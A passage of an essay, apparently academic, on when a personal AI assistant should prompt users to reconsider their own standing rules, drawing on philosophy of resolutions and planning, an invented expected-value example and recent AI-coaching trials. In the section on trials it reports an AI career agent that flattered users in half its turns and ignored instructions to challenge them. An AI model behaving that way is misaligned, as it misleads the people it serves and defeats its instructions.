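As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant weaken its pull when the user's values don't suit her surroundings, and update its record faster at the same time. If it only weakens the pull, the old record remains and can draw her back later. An actual assistant would have to estimate how far someone's values are from those that would suit her, which they acknowledge it could do only through indirect signs.

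### What the model assumes

The lag depends on α, a pull that Tomašev and colleagues assume without measuring. They cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions, including one where people wrote with an opinionated model, but these don't show that an assistant draws people back to their own earlier values. An accurate record also doesn't have to produce a pull. An assistant that knew Ruth liked quiet could use this only to find her a quiet restaurant, without making her like quiet any more.

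Yang's experiment offers slightly more direct evidence, since people who received the suspension letter were more likely to end up favouring suspension than people whose assistant complied. But the experiment lasted one session, and questioning people had about the same effect whether or not the assistant cited their history, so the results can't be used to estimate α.

The model also assumes that moving with one's surroundings is good, since a person is better off the closer her values are to E. The assistant can influence her values only by pulling them towards the past. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady change, any increase in this pull leaves her worse off, but these assumptions make that result almost inevitable. The researchers relate the result to Paul's and Pettigrew's work on changing selves, since an assistant that learns only from the past gives the future self no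 weight.

Surroundings can change for the worse. If everyone at Ruth's publisher starts answering email at midnight, then in the model she is better off once she values this too, and an assistant that reminds her why she kept her evenings free holds her back. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of eroding human rights protections, where an attachment to older values might protect people.

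The model also omits temptation, such as wanting something at night and regretting it the next morning. It has a person's values shift because of her surroundings, her friends, her assistant and small random fluctuations. When Ruth is about to send the email giving up her book, her assistant's pull towards what she has valued for months may be what she needs.

Including temptation would also make fast updating less attractive. In the simulations, the assistant moves its record a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values at each step. One bad night moves the record a tenth of the way towards giving up the book if λ is 0.1, and halfway if λ is 0.5. With the higher value, by morning the assistant has much less of Ruth's earlier values to remind her of.

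## When an assistant should prompt reconsideration

An assistant may hold Ruth to rules she has outgrown if it updates its record slowly, or drop a good rule after a single bad night if it updates quickly. It could avoid both mistakes by keeping the rule and asking her about it. But asking may weaken her commitment to a rule she has good reason to keep, so the assistant needs some way to tell when to ask.

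### The puzzle of plan-worship

Philosophers discuss a version of this problem that concerns people's own plans. Some utilitarians defend a rule against lying by arguing that things go better overall if people follow it. Critics reply that someone who cares only about good outcomes, and knows that a particular lie would do good, has no reason to follow the rule in that case, and that following it anyway would be rule worship.

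Millgram explains that Bratman's defence of planning faces the same complaint. Timna plans to study for the next two hours, which saves her the effort of thinking about films, the gym or extra shifts at a restaurant. But if she would choose better by reconsidering now, keeping to the plan looks like plan-worship.

In his early work, Bratman argues that someone who leaves a plan alone out of a generally useful habit is being reasonable, even if rethinking it would have been better this time. This is convincing as long as Timna never raises the question, but less so once she can see that a change would be better. Bratman later argues that she has a reason to keep her plan even then, because she cares about governing her life over time. He distinguishes this from merely liking consistency, which would only be a concern for mental tidiness.

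An assistant can quickly compare Ruth's plans with her calendar and everything she has told it, so the effort of rethinking them becomes a weaker reason to leave them alone. But she still has to read the assistant's question and think about it, and while she does, she may be tempted to abandon her plans.

### What a resolution is for

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. If she resolves to work this evening because she knows she will want to do something else, and then gives in to that desire, she is usually weak-willed. Someone who only planned to eat at one restaurant and then fancies another is at most fickle.

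Resolutions seem to create reasons out of nothing. Holton imagines a young, healthy smoker who would benefit from giving up soon, though this morning's cigarette will hardly harm her. She has a reason to refuse it if she has resolved to stop today, but not if she has resolved to stop next week. Yet people can't normally give themselves a reason to do something just by deciding to do it.

Holton's solution is to separate reconsidering a resolution from revising it. The smoker's resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when her desire for a cigarette prompts her to. Once she has reopened it, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she might reasonably drop it. An assistant that asks her at breakfast whether she still wants to stop today therefore removes the protection she gave herself when she most needs it.

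Keeping a resolution can also be mere stubbornness. In another of Holton's examples, someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and after one day is desperately thirsty. The resolution had a trivial purpose, and the desire is justifiably much stronger than expected. People also have grounds to reconsider when they believe circumstances have defeated a resolution's purpose, but Holton adds that this belief mustn't be a rationalization produced by the desire.

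If a doctor tells Ruth that running will damage her knee, her rule about running no longer serves her health, and the assistant should suggest she reconsider it. If she mentions her knee only on wet mornings, the knee may be an excuse. An assistant that remembers what she said and when could notice this pattern before she does.

The choir is a harder case because Ruth's doubts about the book threaten the purpose of her rule on invitations, but she made the rule precisely to withstand a wish for company. Holton finds a similar conflict in Kavka's toxin puzzle. Once the person has received the money for intending to drink the toxin, the intention no longer serves a purpose, which is a reason to reconsider it. But the person had to overcome the desire to avoid feeling ill when forming the intention, so that desire is a reason to leave it alone. Holton doesn't think a general rule settles the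 case. The assistant could make Ruth's case easier by asking about the book on a morning when she has no invitation to answer.

Holton also points out that a person who stops to decide whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. This may be the best argument for giving that decision to an assistant. It can check, without involving Ruth, whether her rules still serve their purposes. She then has to reconsider a rule only if the assistant finds a problem with it.

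### Trusting an earlier decision

In *Receptivity and the Will*, Hinchman (2009) thinks that to keep their resolutions people need to trust their own earlier judgement, much as a dancer follows a partner's lead, and he doubts that they need a separate faculty of willpower. This trust includes being ready to reconsider if there is evidence that the earlier judgement was unreliable. People would deliberate compulsively if they trusted themselves too little, and could never change their minds if they did so whatever happened.

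In Hinchman's example, someone who has just started a diet goes to dinner with her in-laws and finds that her mother-in-law has made a cherry pie. If she didn't foresee this when she chose the diet, she may wonder whether to rely on that choice now. But some awkward dinner will always come along, so the pie alone isn't much of a reason to think again. She has a better reason if she finds that sugar cravings are spoiling her concentration, which she hadn't expected.

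On Holton's account, it matters what prompted a doubt, and on Hinchman's, it also matters how well the person decided in the first place. If Ruth had announced her eating rule at one in the morning, after an argument about her weight, an assistant would have a reason to ask about the rule even if nothing had changed since. It should be slower to question a rule she had considered for a month. Often it won't know which happened, because people can announce a carefully considered decision in one line.

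### Plans for unstable lives

Some people have to change their plans so often that they can't treat each change as a special event. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman pays too little attention to how stable a person's surroundings are. Bratman set aside cases in which people drop a plan without reconsidering it, as someone might forget about playing bridge when an earthquake strikes. Makowski thinks that smaller disruptions of this kind are common in many people's lives.

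He therefore adds a norm of plasticity, under which people should leave their plans open enough to change and have alternatives ready. If a tsunami floods the part of Japan a traveller meant to visit, she can plan a trip to Singapore instead, because Japan was only one part of a larger plan to see Asia. Makowski contrasts her with Mark, a businessman who considers nothing but a merger. Mark reorganizes his company and pays for advertising, then loses heavily when the other company finds a better opportunity.

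Mark's story may show only that he relied too much on a partner that hadn't committed itself, which Bratman wouldn't recommend either. Makowski presents plasticity as a supplement to Bratman's theory, and in practice it could spare people many questions from their assistants. The shift worker doesn't want her assistant to ask, every time her hours change, whether she still wants to take an evening course. If she has chosen one with recorded classes, she can watch a recording without changing her larger plan.

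### Filters and overrides

The agent that Bratman and colleagues designed in 1988 must also choose between keeping a plan and rethinking it. It filters out options that conflict with its plan, except those that its override lets through. Bratman and colleagues use Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment, to illustrate how hard it is to set the override. Rosie goes to fix a terminal with a faulty display and brings a new display tube, assuming the old one has burned out.

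If Rosie finds that the contrast is turned off, reconsidering is worthwhile, because turning it up is much cheaper than replacing the tube. If the old tube is repairable, Rosie may spend a long time comparing repair with replacement and gain very little. In other versions, Rosie finds a spare tube of a different kind and ignores it. That is the right choice if the spare is worse, or if it is slightly better but a comparison would take too long. If the spare is better and the comparison would have been quick, Rosie has missed an improvement.

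Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in such cases and bold when it doesn't. No override can get every case right, because that would require knowing in advance what the agent would decide, and then there would be no need to deliberate. Making the override more sensitive reduces missed opportunities but increases wasted deliberation.

They suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, becoming harder to interrupt after too much fruitless deliberation and easier to interrupt after too many missed opportunities. An assistant that learned this way from Ruth would get lopsided feedback. Each time she said she wanted to keep a rule, it would learn that its question had been unnecessary, but it would learn much less about the choirs it never mentioned. It would probably come to ask too rarely.

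In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff published simulations comparing bold and cautious agents, which Cariani describes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. Each agent moved around a grid in a simulated world called Tileworld and earned points by filling holes, while new holes kept appearing. The cautious agent reconsidered its target at every time step, a middling agent did so after a fixed number of steps, and the bold agent waited until it had finished with its current target. The bold agent did best when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time deliberating, and the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast. Cariani prefers to call the bold agent "stubborn", since changing one's plans can be bold too.

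So no single interval would suit every user. Ruth might review her writing hours twice a year, while the carer might need to review her free Thursdays every month. Cariani also objects that a fixed interval doesn't depend on what has changed. In an earlier Tileworld study, the agent reconsidered only when a new hole was worth more points than its current target by a set margin. This rule ties reconsideration to events, but it works only where every option has a score.

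Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. If the check took as much effort as deliberation, the agent might as well deliberate every time. Under this proposal, Ruth's assistant could notice that the invitation came from an old friend, or that she had said she missed singing, without having to work out what a choir would add to her life. A modern assistant usually has more computing power to spare than Ruth has attention, so its checks can be fairly thorough as long as it seldom interrupts her.

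### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers can show how these considerations fit together. Let p be the chance that a policy no longer serves Ruth, and G what she would gain by revising it. Let c be the cost of interrupting her, r the chance that the question causes a lapse from a policy she should have kept, and L what she would lose through that lapse. On this simple model, the assistant should ask if

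p × G > c + r × L.

Suppose her running rule has G = 10, c = 0.5, r = 0.1 and L = 8. The right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. In February nothing has changed and p is 0.05, so the expected gain from asking is 0.5 and the assistant should not ask. In June, after she injures her knee, p rises to 0.6 and the expected gain rises to 6, so the assistant should ask. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile when p is above 0.13.

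Whether an assistant should prompt reconsideration depends heavily on how much harm a lapse would do. Suppose a man recovering from alcoholism never enters a place that serves drink. His rule may now be stricter than he needs, and relaxing it would let him have lunch with friends, but a relapse would be disastrous. If L, the harm from a lapse, is 100 and the other values stay the same, the right-hand side is 10.5, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 10. The assistant therefore shouldn't ask, even if it is certain that the rule is too strict.

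The risk of a lapse can depend on when the assistant asks. It might be one in ten while he is standing outside a bar, but one in a thousand on a quiet morning before he meets his counsellor. At the lower risk, the right-hand side falls to 0.6, so the assistant should ask if p is above 0.06.

The formula also assumes that a person who is asked about a policy that no longer serves her will revise it. If there is only a one in ten chance that Ruth would revise hers, the expected gain in June falls from 6 to 0.6 and asking is no longer worthwhile, although the running is just as bad for her knee. The assistant should then look for a better way to raise the matter, since the result doesn't mean that the rule is safe.

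In practice, nobody can measure a choir and a relapse on the same scale, and the assistant would have to guess the probabilities. It can still learn from Ruth's answers. If she explains that a physiotherapist has examined her knee and approved short runs, p falls, and the assistant shouldn't ask again until it learns something new.

### What should trigger a question

The most reliable trigger for reconsideration is a change in the facts that affects the reason for the rule. A new job may affect when Ruth can write, but it has little to do with why she stopped eating late. The assistant therefore needs to know what each rule is for. When Ruth first announces a rule, the assistant could ask about its purpose and how long she wants it to last.

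Losses that build up gradually are easier to miss, because each one may be small. Ruth might turn down an invitation every week without noticing that her friends have stopped asking. An assistant that had kept count could tell her. Large losses alone don't justify prompting her to reconsider, since anyone who gives up her evenings to write a book expects to miss some dinners. The assistant should compare the losses with what she seemed to expect when she made the rule.

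Distress is harder to interpret. If Ruth is miserable because she has kept her rule and spent another week alone, the rule may be doing her more harm than good. If she is miserable because she ate a sandwich at nine, she may have started using the rule to punish herself. Or she may just be having the kind of difficult evening she made the rule for. The assistant should respond to her distress first and wait until she is calmer to discuss the rule, unless keeping it that night would be dangerous.

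The number of exceptions someone makes to a rule is a poor guide to whether they should reconsider it, unless the assistant also knows the reasons. A runner who stays at home whenever it rains may want a reminder of her rule. Someone who breaks a rule about evenings to sit with a bereaved neighbour may have found a case the rule was never meant to cover. Never making an exception can also be a warning sign, for example if someone has gone running with a fever.

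A review date that Ruth sets herself avoids several of these difficulties. She chooses it in advance, so temptation doesn't determine when the question comes up, and she is less likely to take the question as criticism. But if she sets a review for June and hurts her knee in February, waiting until June could do lasting damage. A better plan would combine a review date with a short list of events, such as an injury, that justify asking sooner.

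She could also say in advance what the assistant should do if she asks to break the rule. The programmer who didn't want complete code had not specified this.

### How to raise the question

The mildest way for an assistant to prompt reconsideration is to ask a question. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, a 2026 study of 38 students who used an AI wellbeing coach for a week, includes a good example. When a student admitted setting unrealistic goals, the coach replied that adjusting goals was normal and asked, "Is there a part of your goal that feels unrealistic?" The study describes how students used the coach, so it can't show whether this question helped.

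The coach's question let the student change part of the goal and keep the rest. Asking Ruth "Do you still want to keep your running rule?" gives her only two options, and she may say yes out of habit. The assistant could instead mention that she has complained about her knee four times this month and ask what she wants from running.

The assistant could suggest a trial, which can teach her something a question can't. She could go to one rehearsal, or rest every third day for two weeks and see how her knee feels. She wouldn't have to admit the rule was a mistake, and she could go back to it afterwards. A trial is a bad idea when one exception could be disastrous, as it might be for the man who avoids bars.

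The assistant could also suggest replacing the rule with a guideline, as therapists do with perfectionists, but Ruth should probably write the guideline herself. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) compared goals people wrote for themselves with goals an AI model wrote for them. The AI's goals were better by the usual criteria, such as being specific and measurable. But on seven-point scales, people's average commitment was 6.05 for their own goals and 4.53 for the AI's, and their average sense of ownership was 6.22 for their own and 4.19 for the AI's. If the same is true of guidelines, Ruth may soon abandon even a well-written one from her assistant and go back to running every day.

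### What trials have tested

Several randomized trials from 2025 and 2026 come close to this question, but none of those described here had an assistant ask people whether to keep a standing personal rule. The closest compared an AI agent built on GPT-4o, which helped young adults reflect on their careers over four days, with a written survey of nearly identical questions. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed all 17,930 turns of the conversations to find out why the agent had done worse than the survey in some respects.

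In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who had talked with the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them. They were also a little more flexible about their careers and, a month later, were exploring a wider range of options. The added doubt counts against the agent because the programme was meant to help people explore careers and commit to one, but a little more doubt might be an improvement for someone with an outdated rule.

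The agent often pressed people to decide. Each decision came up once in the survey, but the agent asked again when someone hesitated. The people it pressed most ended up with the most doubt. Nepal and colleagues suggest that a question from an agent puts more pressure on people than the same question on a form, because people tend to treat the agent as a person waiting for an answer. They recommend limiting how often an agent demands a decision and letting people decline to make one.

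This link between pressure and doubt is only a correlation. People who were already unsure may have hesitated more, which would have led the agent to press them more. But an assistant could easily follow the recommendation. If Ruth says she doesn't know whether to keep her rule, the assistant can stop asking about it.

In the conversations, the agent almost never challenged anyone and praised people in half of its turns, even though it had been instructed to challenge people gently and not to flatter them. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a company still has to check the conversations to know whether its assistant asks people to reconsider.

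In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 543 people, guidance and feedback from a chatbot led to better goals and if-then plans but didn't make people more committed to them. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), a trial with 517 people and a follow-up after two weeks, reports that AI assistance helped people make more progress because they felt accountable to someone. The same sense of accountability could make it harder for Ruth to drop a bad rule if she felt she had to justify herself to her assistant.

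*Bloom* (2025) compared an AI coach for physical activity with a version that had no language model, in a four-week study of 54 people. Data from wearable devices showed no clear advantage for the AI coach. But its users said they were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal and had a broader idea of what counts as activity. Someone with a self-punishing rule about exercise might benefit from both changes, even if she exercised no more than before.

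### When a question weakens a good resolution

Critics could object that an assistant should almost never raise these questions. Holton's account supports this objection, since he thinks a resolution protects a person mainly by keeping them from reconsidering. In his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he argues that a resolution consists of an intention to do something and a second-order intention that stops temptation from changing the person's judgement. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) develops the objection that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily as the first.

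If Liberman is right, people are more vulnerable than Holton supposed, and a badly timed question is more dangerous. But an assistant's record of why someone made a resolution doesn't change when she is tempted. If Ruth asks at midnight whether her rule was ever sensible, the assistant can show her what she wrote in January. This is a reason for it to answer her questions about a rule at any hour, but to wait until she is calmer to ask its own.

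Even a well-timed question could do harm if the assistant asked it too often. If it asked every Sunday whether Ruth still wanted to avoid late meals, she might start to treat the rule as something she decides each week. Some people will do best with an assistant that never asks, and they should be able to tell it not to. They could still let it ask when it sees signs of serious harm, which they may be less able to recognize later.

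### When a person defends a harmful rule

Asking may also fail with the people who most need to reconsider. Suppose Ruth has run through pain since she was fifteen and believes it made her who she is. If the assistant asks whether the rule still serves her, she can defend it better than most people could defend a sensible one. She has had years to work out her answers, and repeating them may leave her more convinced.

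Hinchman argues that someone with reason to mistrust her judgement on a question also has reason to mistrust her judgement that she is reliable on it. Ruth's confidence that she has thought it all through is therefore weak evidence for her rule, because it comes from the same judgement that may be at fault. But the assistant can't treat every good defence of the rule as a sign of faulty judgement, because then nothing she said could count in its favour.

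The assistant needs evidence that doesn't depend on how well Ruth argues. A doctor can examine her knee. If she says that one day's rest would make her give up running, the assistant can suggest that she skip a run to test this prediction, as perfectionists test theirs in therapy. She may refuse, or she may find the day so unpleasant that she won't try again. A therapist can help her through that much better than an assistant can, so the assistant should suggest seeing one if following the rule keeps injuring her.

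Ruth may still decide to keep running, and an assistant that respects her choices can't make her stop. But it can tell her plainly that it thinks the running is harming her, then stop reminding her to go out or congratulating her on the thirteen kilometres.
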